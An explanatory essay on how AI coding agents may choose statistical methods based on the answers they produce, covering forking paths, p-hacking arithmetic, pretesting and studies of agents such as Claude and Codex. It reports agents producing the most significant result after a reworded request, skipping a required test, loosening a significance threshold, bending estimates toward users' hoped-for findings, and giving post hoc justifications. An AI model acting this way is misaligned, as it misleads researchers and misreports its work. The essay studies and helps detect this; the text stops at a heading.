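# Detecting outcome-dependent method choices from an agent's logs and stated justifications

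## What is an outcome-dependent method choice?

A method choice is outcome-dependent if the analyst would have chosen a different analysis method had this one given a different answer, even with the same results from the checks on its suitability. Statisticians have written for decades about people making such choices. AI agents now make them too, because researchers increasingly give an agent a dataset and a question and let it decide how to do the analysis. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents.

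The agent consists of a large language model, which produces text, and software that carries out the commands the model writes. The model writes a command, for instance to open a file or fit a statistical model. The software executes it and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next command. A run lasts from the user's request to the final report. The log, also called a transcript or trace, records the run's messages, visible reasoning, code, tool outputs and files in order.

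Two facts about these systems limit what a reader can learn from a log. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request on the same data can lead to different analyses. Some providers also return only a summary of the model's internal reasoning, so the model may compare methods in reasoning that the log doesn't show.

### The statistical terms, with an example

Suppose a user wants to know whether street lighting makes people feel safer. The dataset covers 40 towns over eight years. For each town and year, it gives the number of lamps per kilometre of street and the residents' average score, from 0 to 100, in a survey about how safe they feel. The user mentions to the agent that lighting ought to help.

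The agent starts with a simple regression, which finds the straight line that best fits the 320 points. The slope of that line is an estimate of the size of the effect. Here the estimate has the unwelcome sign. It is −1.2, so each additional lamp per kilometre goes with a safety score 1.2 points lower.

The software prints a p-value next to the estimate. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines this as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the one observed if every assumption behind the test were correct. The test statistic measures how far the data lie from what the model predicts. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less. One of the test's assumptions is usually that the true effect is zero (the "null hypothesis"). Another is that nobody used interim results to decide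 which analyses to present.

A specification is one complete set of analysis choices: the variable to explain, the sample, the controls, the model and the test. Statisticians also call the variable to explain the "outcome", but in "outcome-dependent" the word means the answer that the method returns. A diagnostic checks whether a method suits the data, without using the answer of interest. In the lighting data, the agent can use the lamp and population columns alone to check whether the brightly lit towns are also the densely populated ones. If they are, the simple regression is suspect, since crowding might lower the safety score by itself.

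Mixing up the effect of lamps with the effect of crowding is called confounding. When the data follow the same towns over several years, a common remedy is to add fixed effects. The lecture slides *Within Variation and Fixed Effects* describe this as subtracting each unit's (here, each town's) average from each variable, which leaves only the comparison of each town with itself in other years. This removes the influence of anything about a town that stays constant, even if nobody measured it. In the slides' real example of 27 observations from four counties, a higher chance of arrest goes with more crime across all the observations (a slope of +0.049) but with less crime within counties (−0.030).

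A change of sign after adding fixed effects is therefore ordinary and not evidence of manipulation. Fixed effects aren't always an improvement, because they don't control for confounders that change from year to year and they discard all the information in the differences between towns. In the invented run, adding them changes the slope from −1.2 to +0.9, the direction the user had in mind.

### The definition

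Write D for the data, g(D) for the results of the diagnostics, T_m(D) for the answer that method m gives, and M for the method the agent ends up using. Gunsilius and colleagues model an agent as a random mapping from data to a reported analysis, with the prompt and the software held constant. Because the mapping is random, the definition has to be about probabilities. The choice is diagnostic-driven if, given g(D), it does not vary with T_m(D):

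Pr(M = m | g(D), T_m(D)) = Pr(M = m | g(D)), for every method m the agent might use.

The choice is outcome-dependent if the equation fails for at least one method. In the lighting example, this would mean that the agent's chance of keeping the simple regression depends on the slope the regression produced.

The definition can also be stated as a counterfactual. A method choice is outcome-dependent if it would change when the answer changed but the diagnostics stayed the same. We can test this exactly on the lighting data by replacing every safety score with 100 minus that score. The simple slope then goes from −1.2 to +1.2 and the fixed-effects slope from +0.9 to −0.9, while the p-values of ordinary two-sided tests and the correlation between lamps and population don't change. An agent that chose fixed effects because of that correlation will choose them again, so if it now keeps the simple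 regression, its original choice depended on the sign of the slope.

The idea descends from Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, who write an analysis of data y as T(y; φ), where φ stands for all the choices about controls, exclusions and comparisons. They separate four procedures:

- a single classical test, with no choices to make;
- a test with φ picked in advance from a set of possible tests;
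- one test, T(y; φ(y)), where different data would have led to a different test;
- "fishing", which means running many tests and reporting the best.

They argue that researchers who deny fishing think they fixed φ in advance, but in fact computed T(y; φ(y)). The forking paths are the analyses they would have run on other data. An analyst can take one of these paths without computing the answers on the others, since a glance at a scatter plot is enough to show the sign of a slope. The definition above is narrower than theirs in that it lets φ depend on the data through the diagnostics and treats only other dependence on the data as a problem.

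The definition keeps any check that consults the answer out of g(D), because if "the sign looks implausible" counted as a diagnostic, practically every choice would be classified as diagnostic-driven. This means that some reasonable choices are classified as outcome-dependent, since a knowledgeable analyst who gets an absurd result is often right to suspect the method. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, distinguishes an agent that weighs new evidence against its prior beliefs in order to be accurate from an agent that distorts the analysis to protect those beliefs, and notes that the two can reach exactly the same conclusion. Either agent makes an outcome-dependent choice if it drops a method because the answer is hard to believe. That classification doesn't settle whether the choice was reasonable or whether the new method is better.

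Hitzig and Stegenga (2020), in *The Problem of New Evidence*, describe two drug trials. In one, a scientist finds no benefit overall, then none when splitting the patients by sex or by age, and finally finds a benefit in young men after combining the two splits. In the other, the scientist names young men in advance, enrols only them, and gets identical numbers. Hitzig and Stegenga conclude that the result found by searching sometimes supports the hypothesis less than the planned one, though not always. Calling a method choice outcome-dependent therefore describes how the analyst reached a result, and how much the choice harms the reliability of findings has to be assessed separately.

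### Two rules, one log

A decision rule is the mapping, stated or not, from what the agent has seen to what it does next. Consider two rules for the lighting data. The diagnostic rule is to add fixed effects if lamps and population density rise together. The sign rule is to add fixed effects if the simple slope is negative. Under the diagnostic rule, the agent leaves this log:

1. It opens the file and prints a summary, in which lamps and population density rise together.
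2. It fits the simple regression and gets a slope of −1.2, with p = 0.01.
3. It writes "likely confounded" and adds town fixed effects.
4. It fits the new model and gets +0.9, with p = 0.03.
5. It reports +0.9 and explains that dense towns have more lamps and lower scores.

Under the sign rule it leaves the same log, down to the last word. The rules part company only on the reversed scores:

| Decision rule | Scores as recorded (simple slope −1.2) | Scores reversed (simple slope +1.2) |
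|---|---|---|
| Add fixed effects if lamps track density | Writes "likely confounded", reports +0.9 | Writes "likely confounded", reports −0.9 |
| Add fixed effects if the simple slope is negative | Writes "likely confounded", reports +0.9 | Keeps the simple regression, reports +1.2 |

The recorded data satisfy both conditions, so both rules prescribe the same next step. The log cannot distinguish the rules because it covers only the data that the agent actually had. The stated justification, meaning the reason the agent writes down, cannot distinguish them either, because "likely confounded" is a fair remark about these towns under either rule. Under the sign rule, the remark is a post hoc rationalization, a reason that was constructed after the choice and did not produce it, though it may still be true. Telling the rules apart would require the runs in the right-hand column of the table,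 which never took place.

The example is tidier than real work, but Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) logged a similar case in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. Two agents got nearly the same negative estimate, and one accepted it while the other suspected confounding and added fixed effects.

### Three forms

The sign rule is an example of switching methods after an unwelcome result, where the agent moves to a method it would not otherwise have used. The agent may switch once, as in the street lamp example, or keep switching until it gets a welcome result, as in the trial that ended with young men.

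Scrutinising only unwelcome answers is harder to spot, because every check in the log can be genuine. Suppose the agent checks population density only when the slope is negative, and adds fixed effects only if the density check then fails. The diagnostic is sound and the agent acts on its result, but if the slope had been positive, the agent would have skipped the check and reported the confounded estimate. Yang tested for this asymmetry by giving agents identical synthetic health records, with the exposure labelled as alcohol in some runs and COVID-19 vaccination in others, and asking whether it caused a cancer. The appropriate regression showed harm. After fitting it, Claude Opus 4.8 ran about 4.5 more commands on average when the exposure was vaccination, compared with 1.1 when it was alcohol.

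The vaccine label might prompt extra care whatever the answer. Yang therefore built a second dataset in which the appropriate regression showed no effect, which made alcohol the label with the surprising answer. Three of the four agents then searched longer under alcohol, which fits better with agents reacting to the answer than with agents always being more careful about vaccines. The gap ranged from large for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which averaged 17.56 commands under alcohol and 14.24 under vaccines, to small for Claude Opus 4.8, which averaged 1.65 and 1.52. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved differently, and its reasoning traces often showed it applying a fixed analytical rule whether or not the interim results suited its prior beliefs.

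An agent can also run a whole set of analyses, treating them all alike, and then choose one based on the results. Gunsilius and colleagues describe an agent that studied immigration and support for the welfare state. It fitted the same regression to six survey questions and chose the one about unemployment because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Earlier in the log, after its first regression, the agent had described going on to the other questions as a breadth check and "not a result-driven decision". Both remarks may have been accurate when the agent wrote them, but reruns on subsamples of the data showed that its choice depended on the result.

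A method choice can depend on outcomes without anyone intending it. Gelman and Loken came to regret the word "fishing" because it suggests a researcher knowingly trying one comparison after another, when a series of sensible decisions, each made in light of the data, has the same effect. Gunsilius and colleagues argue that the same is true of agents, since inspecting the data or revising an analysis after seeing results is enough to make the choice depend on the data, even if the agent isn't deliberately looking for favourable results. The dependence can also come from another part of the system than the language model. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. They found no evidence of deliberate misuse of metrics. But the scoring mechanism that selects experiments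 for the paper had access to results on the test data, which should not be used for that selection, and it favoured experiments with strong test results even where the training or validation results were weak.

### What "outcome" covers

In the systems that Luo and colleagues studied, the choice of method depended on a benchmark score, a measure of performance on a standard task. In the street lamp example, it depended on the direction of an estimate. The best-known version is p-hacking, which means searching or adjusting analyses until the result is statistically significant. Definitions of p-hacking vary a good deal, and those that Hitzig and Stegenga collect range from flexibility in choosing variables and sample sizes to reanalysing data in many ways "to yield a target result". Outcome-dependent choice is broader because it also includes choosing a method to get a null result or a higher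 accuracy figure.

The choice may also depend on whether the result agrees with what somebody expects. In Yang's experiments, the expectation was the agent's own, measured beforehand and not mentioned in the task. The user can also supply the expectation. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), coding agents were told to select, among defensible approaches, the result that "most closely aligns" with a hypothesis. This barely changed the distribution of estimates, but it did change the conclusions, and one agent declared the hypothesis supported almost every time. In one run, that agent skipped a test that its own main specification required, and in another it loosened the significance threshold to include a p-value of 0.10.

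Those agents changed the verdict rule, which turns a set of estimates into a conclusion such as "the hypothesis is supported". An auditor who compared only the estimates would have found almost nothing wrong with these runs, so M has to include the verdict rule along with the regression and the sample.

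## Why does choosing a method by its answer mislead?

A p-value describes a procedure applied to all the datasets that the same source could have produced, including those nobody collected. Software calculates it on the assumption that the analyst would have run the same test on every one of them. If the analyst would have run a different test on some, the p-value does not describe the procedure the analyst followed.

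### One test, many paths

Gelman and Loken admit that this criticism looks unfair to researchers, since it faults them for what they would have done with data that don't exist. They answer that anyone who uses p-values has already accepted this kind of reasoning.

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 psychology paper by Beall and Tracy, who found that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy said they set out to test one hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believe them, but several tests fit that hypothesis. The paper combined red and pink, though a difference in only one of the colours would also have fit the theory. It counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. Another team published a paper on a similar theory in the same journal that year, but compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left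 out the rest. If Beall and Tracy had seen a lot of red in the first days of the cycle, they could have excluded those days and truthfully said they were following the literature.

In deliberate p-hacking, by contrast, the analyst runs the other tests and knows about them. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall in *False-Positive Citations* that many researchers, including themselves, used to readily admit to dropping variables, conditions or participants to reach significance. People thought it was "wrong the way it is wrong to jaywalk". A full log of such work would show the discarded tests.

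Gelman and Loken ask researchers who insist that they fixed their analysis in advance why they didn't register it. They have more sympathy for researchers who admit that other data would have led to a different paper, and who reply that papers should report what turned up. But those researchers can no longer say that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Gelman and Loken say the problem would not be huge in large studies of large effects with precise measurements, but their examples are small, noisy studies.

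### How much the false-positive rate rises

Suppose that there is no effect and that an analyst has two independent tests, A and B, each with a 5% false-positive rate. The analyst runs A, tries B only if A isn't significant, and reports whichever works. The chance of reporting a significant result is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, or 9.75%.

The false-positive rate is also 9.75% in the forking-path version, where an analyst glances at a plot, sees which of the two comparisons is more pronounced, and tests only that one. The result is significant whenever at least one of the two tests would have been, but the log contains only one test.

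When there is no real effect, the chance that at least one of k independent tests is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^k. This chance is 22.6% for five tests and 40.1% for ten, and it first exceeds 50% at fourteen.

Correlated tests inflate the false positive rate less than independent ones. The chance that A or B is significant equals the chance for A plus the chance for B, minus the chance that both are. If each test has a 5% false positive rate and the two are independent, both are significant only 0.25% of the time. Tests on the same dataset usually share most of their observations, so a chance pattern that makes A significant will often make B significant too, which lowers the total. If A and B are really the same test, both are significant 5% of the time and the rate stays at 5%.

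However the tests are correlated, the false-positive rate cannot exceed k times 5%. The Bonferroni correction uses this bound and requires p to be below 0.05/k. It works if k includes every test the analyst might have reported, but nobody knows that number when the analysis follows a forking path. Gunsilius and colleagues observed coding agents applying corrections like this without being asked. The corrections did not make the p-values valid, because the agents had looked at the data before choosing which analyses to correct for.

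An agent that chooses a method by the sign of its answer can bias its results without raising the overall false-positive rate. The sign rule in the street lamp example keeps the simple regression if its slope is positive and otherwise reports the fixed-effects estimate. Suppose that lamps have no effect, both tests are valid and the two estimates are independent. An agent that fixed its method in advance would report a significantly positive slope 2.5% of the time and a significantly negative one 2.5% of the time. Under the sign rule, these figures become 3.75% and 1.25%. The total is still 5%, so checking only the overall rate would not reveal the problem. But the agent reports a positive slope for 75% of datasets instead of 50%, and its average estimate is too high by about 0.4 of the simple regression's standard error.

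Searching does find more real effects. If A and B each have a 30% chance of detecting a true effect, trying both raises the chance to 51%. But a significant result is then weaker evidence. With one planned test, significance is 6 times as likely when the effect is real as when it isn't (30% against 5%). With two, it is 5.2 times as likely (51% against 9.75%). This loss is small, but it grows with the number of choices.

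### The simulations of Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) studied how quickly false positives accumulate in ordinary research. For each scenario, they generated 15,000 random samples, usually with two groups of 20 observations and no true difference between them. They then counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant at the 5% level.

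| What the analyst may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Test two outcome measures (correlation 0.5) and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails, then test again | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or neither | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| Choose the outcome measure and the sample size | 14.4% |
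| Choose the outcome measure, the sample size and the use of gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The top row differs from the 14.3% that three independent tests would have given because the tests are correlated. In the bottom row, a significant result is weak evidence of a real effect. Even if the analyst detected every real effect, significance would be only 1.65 times as likely with an effect as without one. A stricter threshold helps but isn't enough, because with all four choices 21.5% of samples still gave p below 0.01.

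Stopping data collection when the result looks good produces more false positives than many researchers believed. If an analyst first tests at 10 observations per group, then retests after each additional observation per group until the result is significant or each group reaches 50, the false-positive rate is 22%. An agent can do this if it runs its own experiments, but not if its dataset is fixed.

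Simmons and colleagues also used these freedoms in an experiment with real people. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a control song, and then asked for their birth dates. When they adjusted for the age of the students' fathers, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040).

The 60.7% figure assumes an analyst who uses every option and always reports a success, so the rate is lower for someone who gives up after two attempts. On the other hand, the simulations leave out many common choices, such as when to discard a reaction time as too fast. In about 30 articles from one journal, Simmons and colleagues found cutoffs of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, among others, and any of these is easy to defend.

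### When a diagnostic picks the test

Now let a diagnostic choose between A and B. The analyst runs A if the check passes, which happens with probability w, and otherwise runs B. If the result of the check is unrelated to whether either test will be significant, the false-positive rate is

w × 0.05 + (1 − w) × 0.05 = 0.05.

Different data would still have led to a different test, so this is a forking path in Gelman and Loken's sense, but it does no harm. The inflation in the earlier examples arose because the choice depended on the answer.

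Gunsilius and colleagues put the same point formally. For an analysis q fixed in advance, a valid p-value satisfies Pr(p_q ≤ α) ≤ α at any threshold α. If an agent selected q after seeing the data, the relevant probability is Pr(p_q ≤ α | Q = q), where Q is the agent's choice. By Bayes' rule, this equals Pr(p_q ≤ α) times the selection multiplier, Pr(Q = q | p_q ≤ α) / Pr(Q = q). The multiplier is 1 if the agent chose q using a diagnostic unrelated to p_q.

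The density check in the street lamp example is harmless in this way because it uses only the explanatory columns. The usual theory of regression treats those columns as given, so checking them can't distort a test that was already valid.

Many other checks also use the outcome column. Gelman and Loken discuss a study by Petersen and colleagues, which reported that among men of high socioeconomic status, those with bigger arms were more opposed to redistribution. For the American subjects, this interaction between arm size and status was not significant on the original scale of support for redistribution. The researchers removed two questions because their answers correlated poorly with the rest, and the interaction became significant. Poor correlation is a respectable reason for dropping a question, but the same answers determine both the scale's reliability and the estimate, so the check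 and the result aren't independent.

### Diagnostics that are correlated with the answer

The definition of a diagnostic-driven choice has a gap, because an agent can choose strictly by its diagnostics and still report a misleading p-value if those diagnostics are correlated with the answer. Econometricians have studied this problem under the name "pretesting".

Their best-known case concerns two ways of estimating an effect. Ordinary least squares, the simple regression of the earlier example, is precise but wrong if the explanatory variable is correlated with unmeasured influences on the outcome. Two-stage least squares avoids this by using an instrument, a variable that moves the explanatory variable but has no other connection to the outcome. It's less precise. The Hausman test helps researchers choose between them by comparing the two estimates:

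H = n(b_2SLS − b_OLS)² / (V_2SLS − V_OLS),

where n is the number of observations, the b's are the estimates and the V's are estimates of their variances (scaled by n). If H is large, the researcher uses two-stage least squares, and otherwise ordinary least squares. Textbooks present this as a specification check, but the formula contains both answers.

Guggenberger (2008), in *The impact of a Hausman pretest on the size*, simulated the whole procedure with 1,000 observations and five instruments. The strength of the instruments and the correlation with unmeasured influences (0.279) were median values from articles in three leading economics journals. The pretest and the final test each had a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, but the procedure rejected a true null hypothesis 81% of the time. The Hausman test detected the problem in only 19.3% of samples, and the final test gave a false positive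 in practically all the others. In similar settings, always using two-stage least squares without the pretest would have given a false-positive rate of about 3% to 6%.

This happens because the pretest is much less sensitive than the test that follows it. A correlation of 0.279 is too small for the Hausman test to detect reliably with these instruments, but it shifts the ordinary least squares estimate by almost nine standard errors. A larger sample doesn't help in the worst case, because there is always a smaller correlation that the pretest misses but that still distorts the final test. The journal version, *The Impact of a Hausman Pretest on the Asymptotic Size* (2009), shows more generally that the worst-case false-positive rate tends to 100% as the sample grows, even with reasonably strong instruments. In a companion paper on panel data, *The impact of a Hausman pretest on the size of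 a hypothesis test*, Guggenberger shows that the same holds when a Hausman test is used to choose between fixed effects and random effects. An agent that followed this textbook procedure on the 40 towns would be choosing its method by a diagnostic, but its p-value could still be badly wrong.

Guggenberger advises using two-stage least squares throughout, or a more robust test if the instruments are weak. Doko Tchatoka and Wang (2020), in *Uniform Inference after Pretesting for Exogeneity*, point out that many researchers pretest anyway because ordinary least squares detects more real effects, and because estimates chosen by a pretest can be closer to the truth on average than those from either method alone. They found that the bootstrap, which recalculates the test on artificial samples, does not fix the procedure on its own but does when combined with adjusted critical values.

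Pretests are also routine in difference-in-differences studies. Suppose some of the towns install lamps in the fifth year and the others never do. The analyst estimates the lamps' effect by subtracting the change in safety scores in the unlit towns from the change in the lit ones. This estimate is fair only if the scores in both groups would have moved in parallel without the lamps, so researchers check whether they moved in parallel in the years before. Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, examined this check using the designs of 12 published economics papers. He assumed the groups were steadily drifting apart at a rate the check would catch half the time. In the worst case, a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect in 24% of all samples, and in only 13% of the samples that passed the check.

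Bias can be larger in the samples that pass the check. If the lit towns were already improving faster, samples tend to pass when noise hides that earlier drift. Analysts usually measure both the earlier and the later differences against the same reference year, so noise that flattens the earlier trend also tends to inflate the later effect. In 10 of Roth's 12 designs, the bias in the average effect was larger among the samples that passed, by up to 48%, and in the other two it was smaller.

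de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2024), in *Under the null of valid specification, pre-tests cannot make post-test inference liberal*, read these numbers more mildly. They note that the bias grew by more than 20% in only two of the 12 designs, and that half the time the check correctly warns the analyst off. They also prove that if the assumption under test is true, the confidence intervals of analyses that pass contain the true value at least as often as they should in large samples. This holds for most standard checks, however strongly the check and the estimate are correlated.

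The proof covers an analyst who reports the estimate only if the check passes, not one who switches to another method when it fails, as agents often do. In Guggenberger's simulations, the two-stage procedure rejected a true null up to 7.8% of the time even when ordinary least squares was perfectly valid. The theorem implies that the excess comes from samples in which a false alarm made the analyst switch methods. This excess is small compared with 81%, though. Pretests distort results most when the assumption is slightly false and the check is too weak to detect this.

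### Displaying the paths not taken

The trouble comes from analyses the reader doesn't see, so one response is to run and report them all. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the reasonable options for each decision and runs every combination. For the street lamps, there might be 24 specifications, from two methods, two sets of controls, three treatments of missing surveys and two versions of the safety score.

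A specification curve is a chart of the result. Its upper half shows all the estimates in order of size, with their confidence intervals. A grid below has one row for each option, with marks showing which options produced each estimate. The reader checks whether the curve crosses zero and whether the marks for any option bunch at one end. If every fixed-effects estimate is positive and every simple regression estimate is negative, the choice between these methods determines the sign and the other decisions hardly matter.

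Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, drew such a curve from separate runs of AI agents instead of a list of options. The agents used American election surveys to test whether ideology and policy positions are more closely linked in people who watch more television news. The estimates ranged from negative to positive, even among runs an AI auditor had accepted as sound. The grid showed that the agents differed in the number of controls, the regression method, how they calculated standard errors and how they pooled election years.

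Bertran and colleagues also name a weakness of the approach, which is that whoever decides which specifications are reasonable can do so with the results in mind. The estimates on the curve also can't be counted as independent evidence, because all 24 street lamp estimates come from the same 320 observations. If crowding confounds the simple regressions, all twelve of those are wrong. The m-value, the share of acceptable analyses with a result at least as extreme as the reported one, depends on the same judgement about what is acceptable.

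A specification curve shows how much an agent's choice of specification could have changed the estimate, but not why the agent made that choice. If all 24 estimates are nearly the same, even an agent that picked the most favorable one has barely misled readers.

### Reusing data after looking at them

The most general treatment of the problem is the theory of adaptive data analysis. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out that statistical theory assumes analysts choose their hypotheses before they have the data, while in practice analysts keep returning to the same data with new questions suggested by earlier answers. The theory deals with how wrong the later answers can be.

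Choosing a method by its answer can mislead much more than the formula for k tests suggests. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 rows, an outcome and 100 other columns, all of it random noise. An analyst looks only at whether each column correlates positively or negatively with the outcome. She flips the sign of the negative ones, adds up all 100 columns and tests whether the sum predicts the outcome. Each column contributes a small accidental correlation, and after the flipping these are all positive. The sum will typically be about eight standard errors from zero, with a p-value near 10⁻¹⁵. She has checked 100 signs and run one test, but a Bonferroni correction for 101 tests is far too weak, because her last test is one of 2¹⁰⁰ that she might have run.

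One way to reduce the damage is to restrict how much the analyst learns before she chooses a test. If what she has seen fits into b bits, she can choose among at most 2^b tests, and the false-positive rate is at most 2^b times 5%. A single plus or minus sign is one bit, so the limit is 10%, just above the 9.75% for two independent tests. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) develops this idea of limiting description length and combines it with differential privacy, which adds noise to the answers so that they reveal little about any single row. An agent that prints a full regression table after every command sees far too many bits for the 2^b limit to be useful.

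The same paper applies the theory to holdout data, which an analyst sets aside for checking results. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, controls what each query reveals about the holdout so that the analyst can reuse it many times. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Guilt-Free Interactive Data Analysis* that a mechanism of this kind can answer a number of adaptive questions that grows with the square of the sample size, but Hardt and Ullman had already shown that answering more is computationally hard.

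## How often do AI agents choose analyses by their answers?

There is no single rate, partly because studies of this question measure three different things. Spread is how much the results differ when many agents get the same data and request. Steering is how much rewording the request changes the results. Selection occurs when an agent's choice of method depends on answers it has already seen in the same run, and it is the only one of the three that fits the definition of an outcome-dependent choice.

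The street lamp data show how spread, selection and steering differ. If agents chose at random between simple regression and fixed effects, about half would report −1.2 and the rest +0.9, so there would be a large spread without any selection. If every agent followed the sign rule, they would all report +0.9, so there would be selection but no spread. Steering could also occur without selection. The user's remark that lighting ought to help could lead an agent to plan a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the expected direction, before it opened the file and had any answers to choose between.

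### Requests for a significant result

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, a February 2026 working paper, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested how Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents respond to pressure for statistically significant results. They took four published papers with null results, wrote eight prompts, and ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex ten times each on every combination of paper and prompt, for 640 sessions.

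According to *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for auditing specification searches, both agents refused an outright request for significant results and called it misconduct. Both complied when the prompt instead asked for an upper-bound estimate, to be found by "exploring alternative approaches and reporting the most significant one". They wrote nested loops that ran every combination of several choices, including the fixed effects and the calculation of standard errors, and ranked the results by significance. For designs that compare cases just above and just below a cutoff, the choices also included how wide a band of cases to use and how to weight them.

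The agents in those sessions chose analyses by their results when instructed to, which doesn't show how often they would do so without being asked. Their refusals aren't very informative either, since rewording the same request was enough to get them to comply.

The reworded request isn't improper in itself, because someone may want to know how large an effect the data could support. *p-hacking-skills* recommends that the agent compute the upper bound, describe it as the maximum of a search, and warn that its p-value isn't valid. The result becomes misleading when the agent reports it as the only test it ran. In the package's simulations on data with no effect, one automated search reached a one-sided p-value below 0.05 in 64% of cases after trying only about 25 of 25,920 possible specifications.

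Bertran and colleagues measured how much requests of this kind change conclusions. Their 4,946 runs used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. Besides the question about television news, the agents studied whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players and whether AI assistance lengthens programming tasks. The instructions for each question specified the quantity to estimate, so that agents wouldn't disagree merely because they were measuring different things.

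The prompt had five versions. One was neutral, one said the hypothesis was probably false, and one told the agent to assume it was true. The other two told the agent to search exhaustively for the most supportive specification it could defend. The stronger of these added, in capitals, that maximising the evidence was the agent's primary goal.

The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest search prompt than under the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Most of this difference came from the instruction to search. Telling the agent that the hypothesis was true instead of false made only a modest difference, and the p-values under both prompts were similar to those under the neutral prompt. Bertran and colleagues point out that human analysts' prior beliefs were also only weakly associated with their results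 in earlier studies.

The shift of 34 to 66 points combines the effects of choosing analyses by their results and of following other instructions in the search prompts. Those prompts also told agents to use one-sided tests and to prefer assumptions that favoured the hypothesis, and an agent can do both before it sees an estimate. But an AI auditor that read the logs flagged specification search far more often under these prompts, so choosing analyses by their results probably explains part of the shift.

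The auditor rejected 53% and 57% of runs under the two search prompts, compared with 21% to 23% under the other three. Between the neutral prompt and the strongest one, the rejection rate rose from 5% to 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 29% to 84% for Qwen3 Coder. The auditor also rejected runs for other faults, such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity, so these rates don't measure p-hacking alone.

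### Hints about the desired answer

Users probably mention what they hope to find more often than they order an exhaustive search. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested how such hints affected 14 models, using invented monthly prices for 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. By construction, mergers eventually raised prices by 8%, 10% and 7% in three departments and had no effect in three others, an average of about 4.2%. The increases built up slowly, so a competent analysis that pools all departments and months gives only about 2%.

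The neutral prompt began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". The other two began "I want to show that", followed by either the claim that hospitals raise prices or the claim that they do not. Allen and Peterson repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops, which brought the total to 2,160 responses.

When the user wanted to show that prices had not risen, the estimates of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 fell sharply towards zero. When the user wanted to show an increase, estimates tended to be too high. The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often shifted most, so Allen and Peterson conclude that accuracy and resistance to pressure can trade off.

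Part of that trade-off may come from how they measured resistance. For each department, they divided the fall in a model's average estimate by its average estimate under the neutral prompt, so a fall from 8% to 4% counts as 0.5. But in the three departments with no effect, an accurate model's neutral estimate is close to zero, and even a fall from 0.2% to zero counts as 1. Averaging over all six departments can therefore make accurate models look more pliable than they are. The overall price estimates don't have this problem, and those four models still shift strongly on them.

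A bigger limitation for measuring selection is that every "no effect" verdict counts as an estimate of zero in the overall figures. The figures therefore can't distinguish an agent that switched to another regression from one that ran the same regression and described it differently. Allen and Peterson report that the hints changed the methods in some cases. But they coded the agents' answers, not the order in which each agent saw results and made choices, so their study shows that the hints steered the agents but doesn't establish how often agents chose methods for their results.

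Including a researcher's prior belief in the prompt had less effect in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 5 of 20 runs with the belief and 2 without it, and Codex in 4 and 3. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Both agents also fitted fewer models on average when given the belief (43 per run instead of 55 for Claude Code, and 14 instead of 18 for Codex), though the confidence intervals overlap.

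The same comparison covered 193 method decisions, and Claude Code's choice rates changed on 109 of them. With 20 runs per condition, however, a single run going the other way moves a rate by five percentage points, and only 55 rates moved by ten points or more. The changes in Claude Code and Codex were uncorrelated, so the hint didn't push the two agents towards the same methods.

In the same study, telling agents to select the result closest to the hypothesis had a much larger effect, raising the share of runs that supported the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, according to the blog post *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026).

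Confirmatory prompts can also improve an agent's results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested agents on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark in which they try to reproduce published findings from the papers' data and code. Across 54 papers with three runs each, Claude Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right and GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%. For papers that lack the necessary data or code, the agent should recognise that the result isn't reproducible.

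*Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* reports that, with a confirmatory prompt, Codex improved from 62.1% to 74.1% on reproducible tasks, but its success at spotting non-reproducible ones fell from 90% to 60%. The improvement is larger than the usual variation between runs, since Codex's three ordinary runs ranged from 58.4% to 65.3%. The prompt may have made Codex persist for longer. That would help with code that didn't run outside its original setting, which was much of Codex's trouble, but would do harm when a result can't be reproduced. These tasks provide little evidence about how agents choose a method, because the original paper already specifies it.

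### Disagreement between identical runs

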